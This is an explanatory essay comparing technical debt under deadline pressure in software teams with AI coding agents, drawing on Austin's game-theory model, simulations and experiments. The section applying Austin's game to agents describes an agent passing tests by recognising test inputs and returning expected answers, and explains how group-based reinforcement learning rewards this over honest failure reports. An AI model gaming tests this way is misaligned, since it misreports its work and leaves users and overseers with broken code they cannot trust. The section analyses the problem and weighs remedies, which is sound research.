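# Deadline pressure and technical debt in human software teams as an analogy for AI coding agents

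## Technical debt, deadlines and what the comparison claims

In software engineering, technical debt means design or coding choices that save time now but make later changes slower, more expensive or riskier. Programmers who are short of time often take on such debt by skipping a test, copying a block of code instead of reorganising it, or leaving a confusing structure alone because untangling it would mean missing the release date. The program works at release, but whoever changes it next has extra work to do.

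AI coding agents are AI models that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task. Like hurried teams, they can leave behind code that passes today's check but is harder to maintain. Researchers therefore ask whether what they know about such teams explains the agents' behavior, and whether the habits that limit technical debt in teams would also work for agents. AI safety researchers care because an agent that neglects later consequences can do harm without seeking power.

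### Cunningham's metaphor

The debt metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. His team had grown the program from a working prototype and rewritten its mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt", he wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. He also observed that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. The customer may therefore have no way of telling that the debt exists.

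In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham said that by debt he meant code that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, written as cleanly as that understanding permits. As the team learns how the program should have looked, it repays the debt by refactoring, which means improving the code's structure without changing what it does. Cunningham complained that bloggers had confused this idea with writing code poorly and planning to do a good job later.

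The looser sense still became the common one. In *Managing Technical Debt* (2008), the consultant Steve McConnell described technical debt as delayed work that results from shortcuts, usually taken to meet a calendar deadline. Studies of deadlines use the term in roughly this sense.

### Principal and interest

The principal of a technical debt is the work needed to fix the shortcut. The interest is the extra work that the shortcut adds to every change made before the fix. Martin Fowler (2019) gives an example in *Technical Debt*. A new feature would take four days in a clear module but takes six in a confusing one, so the interest is two days. Cleaning up the module takes five days. Cleaning up first is therefore slower for a single feature (nine days against six) but faster for three similar features (17 days against 18).

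Suppose a developer can add a new payment method properly in five days, or in three by copying the code for an existing one. The shortcut saves two days, but every later change to the payment code takes half a day longer because someone has to make it in both copies. After *n* later changes, the net saving is 2 − 0.5*n* days, so it falls to zero after four changes, and from the fifth on the shortcut has taken more time overall. If merging the two copies takes three days, it saves time only if there are more than six further changes.

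So whether the shortcut was a mistake depends on how many changes follow, which the developer may not know. It also depends on whose time is counted. If a colleague makes the later changes, the developer still saves two days, but the colleague spends the extra time those changes take.

Repaying technical debt later tends to cost more than doing the work properly at the start, because someone must first remove the quick version. McConnell illustrates this with labour at $600 a day. The good solution takes ten days and costs $6,000. The quick one takes two days and costs $1,200, but replacing it later takes twelve days, and until then the team pays interest of half a day's extra work a month. The total is between $9,000 and $10,200 if the replacement arrives within six months. He still thinks some debt is sensible, because a delay can cost more in lost sales than the later repair, and a company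 that retires a system never has to repay its debt. He also urges teams to look for a third option, a fairly quick solution that they can isolate from the rest of the system so that it generates no interest.

The metaphor has two weaknesses that affect any argument built on it. First, interest on a loan accrues with time, but Fowler notes that interest on code falls due only when someone has to work on that code, so a terrible module that nobody touches incurs none. Second, nobody can measure principal or interest well. Fowler invented the figures he uses, and he regards real estimates as rather inaccurate.

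### Debt by choice and debt by accident

McConnell separates intentional debt, such as temporary code that keeps two databases in step until a planned merge after the release, from unintentional debt, such as a junior programmer's bad code. When a team takes hundreds of tiny shortcuts, such as vague variable names and missing comments, the debt falls somewhere between the two. McConnell compares these shortcuts to credit card spending and thinks they bring no net benefit even within the first development cycle.

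Some programmers would not call messy code a debt, since nobody decided to take it on. Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, uses the word for both deliberate and inadvertent debt, and also distinguishes prudent debt from reckless debt. A team may take on debt deliberately and prudently, after weighing an early release against the work of repairing the code later, or deliberately and recklessly, because it thinks it has no time for clean code. A team that is ignorant of good design may take on reckless debt without noticing. Debt can also be prudent and inadvertent, when a team does good work but realises only afterwards what the design should have been. This was Cunningham's original case, and Fowler considers it inevitable even for excellent teams.

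The distinction between deliberate and unnoticed debt matters most for the comparison with agents. In the usual account of deadline pressure, a developer knows a better way, lacks the time, and chooses the worse one. Remedies for deliberate debt rely on that knowledge. McConnell suggests that teams list each shortcut with the estimated effort to repair it, and refuse any shortcut too small to be worth listing. Teams can't do this for debt they haven't noticed.

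An agent that can write the sounder version, but writes the quick one when its instructions or rewards favour speed, resembles the developer who cuts corners, and changing its incentives should change the code. An agent that writes much the same code under every incentive is more like McConnell's junior programmer, and extra time would improve its code very little. The finished code looks the same in both cases, so only experiments that vary the pressure can distinguish them.

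*Reframing Technical Debt*, a report by Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues on a workshop held in November 2024, warns that an industry using AI tools to produce vast quantities of code risks large volumes of unanticipated debt. Such debt is hard to measure because a repository contains little evidence of what developers intended. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), leaves intention out. It uses static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, and counts security problems, errors in behaviour and code smells as debt. Code smells are patterns that do not break the program but make it harder to understand or change. The paper likens its reliance on commits openly labelled as AI-written to research on self-admitted technical debt, the part that developers record in comments such as "TODO", and both depend on what someone chose to label.

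### Deadlines and the practices of a team

A team is under schedule pressure when its work requires more time than the deadline allows. A deadline is unrealistic when nobody can meet it without lowering quality. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) calls deadlines a leading cause of technical debt but also describes the empirical findings on their effect as inconclusive. The link is not obvious in theory either, since very aggressive deadlines may prevent shortcuts in Austin's model.

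Many teams work in sprints, short fixed periods, often of two weeks, and show finished work at the end of each one. Every sprint therefore ends in a small deadline at which the team has to show a feature, and it is hard to judge the state of the underlying code from seeing a feature.

Developers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main code after review. In code review, someone other than the author reads the code and can ask for corrections or reject the change. This gives the team a chance to catch shortcuts that customers would not see.

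Code ownership is the lasting responsibility of a named person or team for a part of the code. It changes the trade-off in the payment example because an owner who takes the shortcut can expect to make the later changes. Refactoring reduces the principal. Because it adds no feature that a customer could notice, it often gets too little time unless the team sets some aside.

### How a coding agent works and what its training rewards

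*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes a coding agent from a chatbot that writes code because the agent acts on a live environment. It inspects the repository (the project's store of code), runs programs, uses tools such as a command line, and changes files and processes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, such as a note that it has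 added the requested file, and control returns to the user. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. The loop has no step that brings the agent back six months later to work with what it wrote.

Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring attempts more likely. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an attempt at a coding task scores 1 if all the task's tests pass on the final code and 0 otherwise. Intermediate steps receive no reward, and no second model evaluates the result.

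Training relies mostly on two kinds of test to check an agent's code. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the agent's change and must pass after it, check that the agent completed the task. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it, check that the agent broke nothing. The training tasks in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) include both kinds, and *GLM-5* reports more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes rewards computed from compilation and unit tests, with no human grading. These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, but they are weak evidence about how the strongest models learned to code, because none of the models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

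Pass-to-pass tests protect future work to a degree, since they penalise an agent for breaking old features that have tests. They don't measure structure, so a tidy solution and a tangled one could both pass. In arguing for a trained model as an additional grader, *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that test results cannot effectively distinguish two attempts that both succeed.

Benchmarks judge agents in much the same way. SWE-bench, the best known, consists of real issues from public repositories, and an agent resolves one when the tests pass. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing pull requests written by agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. Those agents are old by now, and unlike human contributors, they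 had no chance to revise their work after comments. A refusal also doesn't prove that the code contains debt. Even with these limits, the gap between passing the tests and being fit to merge is large.

### Four claims to test

Stated loosely, the comparison is nearly impossible to refute, because any bad code can pass for the product of haste. It becomes testable when broken into four claims, each of which should hold for teams and for agents alike:

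1. Time or effort is scarce.
2. Missing the target brings a penalty.
3. Whoever judges the work cannot see the shortcut.
4. The cost of the shortcut falls later, or on someone else.

Scarcity is less straightforward for an agent than for a team. An agent has no working week, but it does have limits. In the training of *Rufus-Air*, an attempt ends when the agent uses up its allowance of tool calls or reaches the maximum length of text the model can handle. It is an open question whether such limits affect an agent's code the way a deadline affects a tired developer's. An agent may also write poor code with most of its allowance unused, in which case scarcity during the task doesn't explain the poor code.

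AI coding agents can face a penalty like the one for missing a deadline, but it applies during training. An all-or-nothing score gives a nearly finished solution no more credit than no solution, which is harsher than most managers would be. A developer who dreads a missed release is responding to a penalty still to come, while an agent working for a customer may face no penalty and only be carrying over habits that training rewarded.

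Whether a shortcut stays hidden depends largely on how the code is checked. Tests don't detect duplicated code, so it can go unnoticed until a maintainer reads the pull request. METR's result suggests that maintainers do find things to object to in code that passes its tests.

The claim that the harm comes later has the most direct experimental evidence on agents, and that evidence conflicts. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the versions that matched the original behaviour in tests, then gave an agent a follow-on task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, agents resolved fewer tasks when they started from agent code. In the worst case, the rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%.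 Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted the gap better than standard measures of complexity, which mostly failed to explain it.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that built on their own earlier changes with agents that built on the developers' changes, using sequences of three real maintenance tasks in 50 Python projects. Agents did worse on their own code by 5.6 percentage points on average. But two-thirds of the projects that agents had already changed were failing tests from earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved.

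Patel and colleagues' agent code had also passed its tests, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Differences in size may partly explain this. In Pan and colleagues' work, the typical project has under 2,000 lines and the typical developer's change is 17 lines, while Patel and colleagues saw their largest drop on a benchmark of long edits across many files. If Pan and colleagues are right, most of the problems agents leave behind are more like unnoticed faults than deliberate shortcuts, since the agents never saw the tests their code failed. In both experiments, another agent inherited the code, so neither group measured how much work it takes a human developer to take over.

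## Models of why developers take shortcuts

*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, includes a case cited by Robert Austin, then a professor at Harvard Business School. A team of developers was working to a deadline on software that would run a manufacturing company's new plant. They knew that failures would be expensive, but when they fell behind, they chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, at a time when their own part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline. A few months later the software failed as they had expected, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

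These developers took the shortcut even though they understood the consequences. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Austin offers an explanation from game theory. The developers in his model care about quality, but they also fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, and under some conditions this fear leads them to take shortcuts.

### A game between two developers

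Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, describe the full game. Two developers work for the same manager and compete for her favour, which brings promotions and pay rises. Each receives a task with a deadline, which has the same probability *p* of being unrealistic for both developers. One may get an unrealistic deadline while the other gets a realistic one, and neither knows which kind the other got.

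A developer with a realistic deadline delivers good work on time and has nothing to decide. A developer with an unrealistic deadline must either do good work and report a delay, or take a shortcut and deliver poor work on time. The manager can't tell good work from poor work, and when a complex system fails later, she can't trace the fault to the developer who caused it.

The game has three penalties:

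- *C* is the career penalty. A developer pays it for reporting a delay when the colleague appears to be on time. If both report delays, neither looks worse than the other and neither pays.
- *Q1* is the quality penalty when one developer takes a shortcut. Both pay it, because poor software damages the reputation of the whole company.
- *Q2* is the quality penalty that both pay when both take shortcuts.

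Austin's argument needs *C* to be greater than *Q2*, and *Q2* to be greater than *Q1*, which is itself above zero.

Suppose a developer has an unrealistic deadline and believes that her colleague is honest, meaning that he reports a delay whenever his own deadline is unrealistic. If she reports a delay, she pays *C* only if his deadline happens to be realistic, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If she takes a shortcut, she pays *Q1*. Honesty therefore pays when

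(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q1*, that is, when *p* ≥ 1 − *Q1*/*C*.

With *Q1* = 2 and *C* = 4, the threshold is 0.5. The table gives her expected cost at three values of *p*, with *Q2* = 3.

| *p* | Honest colleague: she reports a delay | Honest colleague: she takes a shortcut | Colleague takes shortcuts: she reports a delay | Colleague takes shortcuts: she takes one too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
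| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

At *p* = 0.4, a developer loses less by taking the shortcut, whatever the colleague does. This is a prisoner's dilemma because both developers would do better if both were honest. Averaged over all tasks, including those with realistic deadlines, each developer loses 0.96 per task when both are honest and 1.44 when both take shortcuts.

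Above the threshold, a developer does best to be honest if her colleague is honest, but to take a shortcut if her colleague takes shortcuts. A colleague who takes shortcuts always appears to be on time, so a developer who reports a delay is certain to lose *C*, while one who takes a shortcut loses at most *Q2*, which is less than *C*. Mutual shortcut-taking is therefore an equilibrium at every value of *p*, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Above the threshold, mutual honesty is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt each other.

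Austin predicts that developers above the threshold will settle on honesty because it leaves both of them better off, but this requires a lot of trust. At *p* = 0.6, a developer needs to be about 87% sure that her colleague is honest before reporting a delay becomes the better choice for her. At *p* = 0.9 she needs to be about 64% sure, and even if every deadline were impossible she would need to be 60% sure. Given these requirements, it is not surprising that shortcuts persisted well above the theoretical threshold when Basten and colleagues had students play the game.

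### Why Austin wanted more impossible deadlines

Below the threshold, every developer who gets an unrealistic deadline takes a shortcut, so the share of tasks done with shortcuts equals *p* and grows as deadlines get tighter. At the threshold, this share drops to zero if developers settle on honesty.

A manager who adds slack to the schedule can therefore cause developers to take more shortcuts. In the example, easing deadlines so that *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the share of tasks with shortcuts from zero to 40%. Easing them further would reduce that share, but it would return to zero only if every deadline were realistic.

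Austin advised making unachievable deadlines more common. If developers miss deadlines all the time, missing one carries little stigma, and they have less reason to hide a delay by doing poor work. He wanted managers to plan with estimates that include slack, but give developers deadlines shorter than the best estimate, as stretch goals that few people regularly meet. According to INFORMS, he also suggested that developers who habitually miss deadlines may produce better long-term results than those who seem better managed and rarely miss them.

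The scheme depends on developers taking the deadlines seriously while knowing that most are impossible. Basten and colleagues doubt that such deadlines would motivate anyone. They also think the game fits agile teams poorly, since people who talk every day will discuss their deadlines and the policy behind them.

Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, finds the analysis interesting but of no practical use, because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties. Without estimates of *Q1* and *C*, a manager can't tell which side of the threshold the team is on, and so can't predict whether tighter deadlines will reduce shortcuts or increase them. Jones also considers lowering *C* directly, by not penalizing developers for delays. Developers might then ask for more time whether they needed it or not, although the more capable ones could still gain by finishing on time.

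His other suggestion is regular code review, which makes a lone shortcut more likely to be discovered. In the game, review adds a personal penalty to the shared one. If the expected personal penalty were 1 for every shortcut in the example, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Review seems a better way to encourage honesty than impossible deadlines, provided that reviewers have time to look and aren't taking shortcuts themselves.

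### How much developers care about later costs

Austin's game doesn't account for delay, so *Q1* counts in full, even though the crash in the plant case came months after the deadline. *Q1* may also be very small. *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality*, an article about Austin's study published on the software testing site StickyMinds, quotes a developer who complains that programmers get into trouble for spending too long on testing, while "no one ever, ever got a bad review" for sloppy code.

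People commonly give less weight to outcomes that are further off, which psychologists call temporal discounting. Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, looked for it in 33 employees of two large software companies in Greece. Participants imagined managing a project with a week to spare. They could spend five days either building a feature planned for the next iteration or integrating a new library (a package of ready-made code) that added no feature but had a 60% chance of saving work later. They stated how many days the library would have to save, if it worked, for them to prefer it on projects of one, two, three, four, five and ten years.

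A saving of 8.3 days would repay the five days on average, since 60% of 8.3 is 5. Answers ranged from 1 to 80 days, and people generally wanted more days for longer projects. The researchers converted each person's answers into an annual discount rate, ln(*F*/*P*)/*t*, where *P* is the saving demanded in a one-year project, *F* the saving in a longer one, and *t* the difference in length in years. Someone who wants 10 days from a one-year project and 20 from a two-year project has a rate of ln 2, or 69%. The median rate was about 70% at two years and fell to roughly 40% by the fifth year, both far above ordinary interest rates. Three people at one of the companies didn't discount.

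Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated the survey with 129 professionals and students in several countries and found the same pattern. People who had been responsible for more kinds of work, such as testing, maintenance or project management, discounted future outcomes less, while age, training and years of work made no detectable difference. The researchers speculate that people with broader experience find it easier to picture distant outcomes and other people's positions.

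Developers could also give these answers without being impatient, if they simply want a steady return each year. One participant wrote that the library had to make up for the time spent on it "at least over every year". Someone who thinks this way might ask for 10 days in a one-year project, 20 in a two-year project and 50 in a five-year project. The formula would then give 69% at two years and 40% at five, almost exactly the reported medians. The replication used the same question, so it can't settle which explanation is right. The surveys do show that developers want a larger return on an investment when the project is longer, but the rates are weak evidence of how much developers neglect the future.

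If developers do discount future penalties, Austin's threshold rises. Suppose the penalty of 2 arrives a year after the shortcut. A developer with a discount rate of 70% treats it as about 1, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At a rate of 20%, it rises to 0.59.

Researchers know little about how developers weigh such costs in real projects. *Trade-off Decisions Across Time in Technical Debt Management* (Becker, Chitchyan and colleagues, 2018) found that studies mostly apply engineering measures to an idealised decision process and rarely examine how people decide. Of 240 papers on technical debt, only nine looked at concrete decisions in software projects.

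### Applying the game to coding agents

Austin wrote about people. The application to coding agents that follows is an inference, and neither he nor Basten and colleagues make it.

The two rival developers correspond most closely to a group of attempts by one model at the same training task. The manager corresponds to a program that checks only whether the tests pass. The probability *p* becomes the share of tasks that the agent cannot properly complete, perhaps because a test is faulty or the limit on tool calls is too low. Reporting a delay corresponds to stopping and saying the work is unfinished. A shortcut is code that passes the tests without doing the required work, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. *C* is the score that an attempt loses by failing when other attempts pass.

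*Q1* and *Q2* have no obvious counterpart for a coding agent, since its score usually depends only on the tests. If the agent faces no later penalty, *Q1* is 0 and the threshold, 1 − *Q1*/*C*, rises to 1. An honest attempt is then never better than a shortcut, and the two tie only when every task is impossible and every other attempt is honest too.

One common form of reinforcement learning judges each attempt by how far its score is above or below its group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task. In seven, it honestly reports failure and scores 0. In one, it cheats the tests and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above average and each honest attempt is 0.125 below. Training then makes cheating more likely and honest reporting less likely, even though honest reporting was the best anyone could have done.

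If all eight attempts had been honest, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the task. This corresponds to Austin's world without stigma, in which everyone is late and nobody suffers for it, but a single cheat is enough to disrupt it. If all eight had cheated, the scores would also have been equal, and training would not have changed the habit. A lone honest attempt among seven cheats would have scored 0.875 below the average.

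Austin's remedy would therefore backfire on such an agent, because each extra impossible task is another one on which it can score only by cheating. Changing the other terms of the game is more promising. The agent's developer could give partial credit for an honest report of failure, which lowers *C*, but Jones's worry about people who always ask for more time applies here too, because the agent might learn to give up on tasks it could have finished. The developer could also penalise cheating. If detected cheats scored −1 and undetected ones still scored 1, a checker would have to catch more than half of them to make cheating score worse on average than an honest failure, which scores 0.

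The comparison is loose because Austin's developers foresee penalties and choose, whereas training changes how likely a behaviour is, whether or not the AI model represents penalties or choices. Austin's game also concerns tasks that nobody can finish properly in the time available, but much technical debt arises on tasks that an agent could do well. Suppose a tidy approach finishes in time in seven attempts out of ten, and a quick, messy one in eight. If the tests give full marks to both when they finish, the messy approach has the higher average score, so training favours it. If both always finished, their average scores would be equal.

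### What pressure does over a whole project

A game about one decision leaves out what happens when the consequences of many decisions pile up. Simulation models are meant to capture this by tracking quantities such as unfinished tasks, undetected errors and exhaustion from day to day, each of which can affect the others.

*Dynamics of concurrent software development* (Rahmandad and Weiss, 2009) models organisations that work on several releases of a product at once. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, describes how pressure works in this model. Developers work harder, but they also start to leave out requirements, code reviews, unit tests and documentation. Quality falls and maintenance takes more effort. The organisation also spends too little time improving its tools and methods, so it becomes less able to produce software.

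The releases share staff and code, which makes this worse. Faults in one release take people away from the next, and the developers still working on that next release have less time and more reason to skip a review. An organisation can recover from a short overload, but beyond a tipping point, repairs create pressure faster than staff can relieve it.

Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development* offers a related model, drawing on 70 interviews about two products of similar size and location at a large IT company. One product had started well but ran into delays and quality problems, while the other's releases came out on time and in good condition. Rahmandad describes an "adaptation trap" that can produce such a decline. When managers raise the workload, they see more features almost at once. The extra bug reports from customers and the difficulty of building on worse code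 come later, when managers may already have raised the workload again. In *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) conclude that well-meaning managers who search for the best workload step by step will systematically overload their organisations. Unlike the plant case, this model doesn't require anyone to knowingly introduce a fault.

How often a team faces a deadline also matters. Van Oorschot, Sengupta and van Wassenhove, in *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, simulated a project to write satellite telemetry software in 260 working days. At the start the simulated team doesn't know about 35% of the work. It believes that it needs 945 person-days, when the full job takes at least 1,485 at its normal pace. The researchers ran the project with a single deadline at the end and then with up to thirteen deadlines at equal intervals. These are some of the results:

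| Working days between deadlines | Undetected errors, fixed requirements | Undetected errors, changing requirements | Effort in person-days, fixed requirements | Days to finish, fixed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 239 | 239 | 1,361 | 280 |
| 130 | 198 | 201 | 1,291 | 262 |
| 52 | 160 | 191 | 1,291 | 262 |
| 29 | 189 | 401 | 1,311 | 264 |
| 20 | 416 | 839 | 1,302 | 264 |

With one distant deadline, the team takes 137 days to notice that it is short of time. It then works overtime until day 211, when it becomes too exhausted to continue at that pace. With a deadline every 20 days, it has to deliver before it has learned much about the work. It finishes the first part a day late, which leaves less time for the second, and it never has long enough to recover before pressure builds again. In both cases, people under pressure make more mistakes and catch fewer of them. Deadlines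 about two to three months apart work best. *Deadlines help Project Teams face Pressure*, van Oorschot's 2019 summary of the later journal version, gives the same advice.

In the table, moving from 52-day to 20-day intervals adds two days to the project and less than 1% to the effort, but it multiplies undetected errors by 2.6. A manager who watched only dates and budgets would see almost no difference. The exact figures deserve little trust because they depend on assumptions about how fast people tire and learn, and nobody has had real teams build the same product under each schedule. The error count also leaves out tangled design.

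Constant deadline pressure eliminates shortcuts in Austin's model, but frequent pressure leads to more errors in the simulation by van Oorschot and colleagues. The results differ because the developers in each model have different options. Austin's developers never get tired, and they can admit to a delay, with a penalty that shrinks as delays become common. In the simulation, the team prioritizes the schedule, so pressure leads to overtime and mistakes. Whether tight deadlines help may therefore depend on whether people can safely miss them.

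Only part of this carries over to coding agents. Agents don't get exhausted or quit, so the mechanism that causes much of the damage in van Oorschot and colleagues' simulation is missing. The mechanism that passes faults from one release to the next in Rahmandad and Weiss's model does carry over, because it requires only a shared codebase and a person or agent who has to build on it.

### Faster work or more work

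The simulation models and the measured results seem to disagree about effort. Kuutila and colleagues list twelve cost or process models with an assumption about how compressing the schedule affects total effort. The assumption is that effort rises in eight models, falls in two, and can rise or fall in the other two. Among studies using company data or experiments, they found seven in which time pressure made development more efficient, two in which it helped up to a point, and only two in which it made development less efficient.

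The models and the measured studies may conflict partly because they cover different periods. Experiments end when the participants finish the task, and project records often end at delivery, while several of the models also include later repairs. In the earlier example of the copied payment code, a study that ended at release would record the two days saved but none of the extra work afterwards. Most of the measured studies that looked at quality found that it fell under pressure, which is consistent with developers finishing faster by leaving work for later.

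The models could also be wrong. Kuutila and colleagues recount an early comparison of 47 projects in which compressed schedules were associated with more effort in some cases and less in others. Another early study concluded that the assumptions behind the established cost models were probably all invalid. Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because modellers often rely on interviews with managers or borrow from earlier models, as van Oorschot and colleagues did. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same code for years after release and count the hours people spend changing it.

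## Experiments on people working to deadlines

Researchers can't easily tell from project records whether a deadline caused poor work, because a project's difficulty may make it both late and full of faults. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving similar people the same task under different deadlines. Basten and colleagues did this to test Austin's game twenty years after he published it, and they say theirs was the first such test. They ran two studies at a German university with students who were finishing a software development course in which they had built a product with customers from industry.

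### Austin's game played for money

In the first study, 48 students read a description of the game and chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut, without writing any code. The probability *p* of an unrealistic deadline was 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, with twelve students at each value. Each student played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another. A round earned eight points minus any penalties. The penalties were the same as in the worked example above, so the predicted threshold was again 0.5.

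In the second study, 124 other students wrote simple web pages in HTML, with *p* at 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They played eleven rounds with the same partner. Several students in the first study had changed their behaviour in the last round because their partner could no longer take revenge, so the researchers told the new students only that there would be 10 to 15 rounds.

| Study | *p* | Shortcuts as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks | Austin's prediction for all tasks |
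|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.4 | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Choices only | 0.6 | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| Choices only | 0.75 | 44% | 33% | 0% |
| Choices only | 0.9 | 21% | 19% | 0% |
| Web pages | 0.4 | 58% | 26% | 40% |
| Web pages | 0.5 | 45% | 24% | 0% |
| Web pages | 0.7 | 37% | 27% | 0% |
| Web pages | 0.9 | 40% | 36% | 0% |

Students with an unrealistic deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common, as Austin expected. The effect was strongest in the first study at *p* = 0.9, where nearly everyone was honest after the change of partners. But shortcuts did not disappear at 0.5 in either study, and at 0.6 and 0.75 students still took them at more than 40% of unrealistic deadlines.

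The share of all tasks done badly matters more to people who use or maintain the software, and on that measure the second study goes against Austin. Students at *p* = 0.9 took a shortcut at 40% of their unrealistic deadlines, compared with 58% at *p* = 0.4, but they faced twice as many of them. They therefore did 36% of all their tasks badly, the highest share in that study. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can be software engineering's "best friend", but only the first study's result at *p* = 0.9 supports a claim that strong. They admit that such a high rate of impossible deadlines might be unworkable in a company.

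The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The main test treats the first study's 1,524 decisions as independent, although they came from 48 people who were reacting to their partners. Basten and colleagues also compared pairs of students, which avoids much of this problem. In that comparison, the trend towards honesty had a p-value of 0.105 in the first 24 rounds and 0.023 in the last 24. (A p-value, which is unrelated to Austin's *p*, is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the deadlines made no difference.) For the web pages, the p-value was 0.173, so that study provides little evidence of a trend.

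### Why honesty needed more pressure than predicted

In a test session, Basten and colleagues used penalties that gave a predicted threshold of two-thirds, but players failed to settle on honesty even at *p* = 0.9. This suggested that the predicted threshold might be too low. The researchers then chose different penalties, which lowered the predicted threshold to 0.5.

Basten and colleagues suggest that risk aversion explains the gap. In the earlier table of expected costs, reporting a delay at *p* = 0.9 loses 0.4 or 5.8 points depending on the partner, while a shortcut loses 2 or 2.9. Someone who dislikes gambling may prefer the shortcut even when she thinks honesty would lose fewer points on average. They also suggest that programming experience encourages shortcuts, but they found no significant effect of experience in their own regression.

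Doubt about the partner would raise the threshold even among players who don't mind risk. At exactly 0.5, honesty and a shortcut are equally good for a player whose partner is certain to be honest, so the slightest doubt makes the shortcut the better choice. Above 0.5, the confidence in her partner that she needs to choose honesty falls, to about 87% at 0.6 and 64% at 0.9. Since people differ in how much they trust a stranger, shortcuts would probably decline gradually above 0.5 instead of stopping there.

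Trust is probably also easier to build when nearly every deadline is impossible. After each round, students learned whether their partner had delivered good work, but not whether the partner's deadline had been realistic. A partner who always takes shortcuts still delivers good work when he has enough time, which happens in 40% of rounds at *p* = 0.6 but only 10% at *p* = 0.9. Suppose a player initially thinks her partner is equally likely to be honest or to always take shortcuts. After one good delivery at *p* = 0.9, she would be 91% sure he was honest, which is more than enough. At *p* = 0.6 she would be only 71% sure, and would need three good deliveries in a row to pass 87%. Basten and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the near-complete honesty of practised players at 0.9.

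A real company might need more pressure than the laboratory did. Austin's developers take their shortcuts in private, so colleagues get much less evidence of who is honest and can't easily retaliate. The career penalty in the experiments was also only 20 cents in the first study and about 67 cents in the second. People may be more willing to risk 20 cents on a stranger's honesty than to risk a promotion on it. *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* warns that a realistic reward for performance is hard to design, partly because money matters less to open-source developers than to those in industry.

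Some independent evidence supports the idea that pressure makes people more candid. The review by Kuutila and colleagues describes an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news about a project and felt more personal responsibility to do so. In another experiment, people were less inclined to continue a troubled project when time was short. Neither result depends on most deadlines being impossible.

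### Testing and reviewing against the clock

In Austin's game, a developer decides whether to do good work. Other experimenters have measured how well people work when they try to do the job properly but have less time.

*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) compared students in Finland who looked for defects in a text editor with and without a time limit. The researchers had added 24 defects to those the editor already had. One year, 79 students tested it for two hours in a supervised classroom. The next year, 51 students tested the same features in their own time with no time limit, and reported spending 9.87 hours on average. The students with the two-hour limit found fewer defects each (7.58 against 11.28) but more per hour (3.79 against 1.14).

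The researchers then pooled the reports of randomly chosen students to see how many different defects a group would have found. Five hurried testers, working ten hours in total, found an average of 19.32 defects, 71% more than one unhurried tester found in almost the same time. Two hurried testers matched the unhurried one with 59% less effort.

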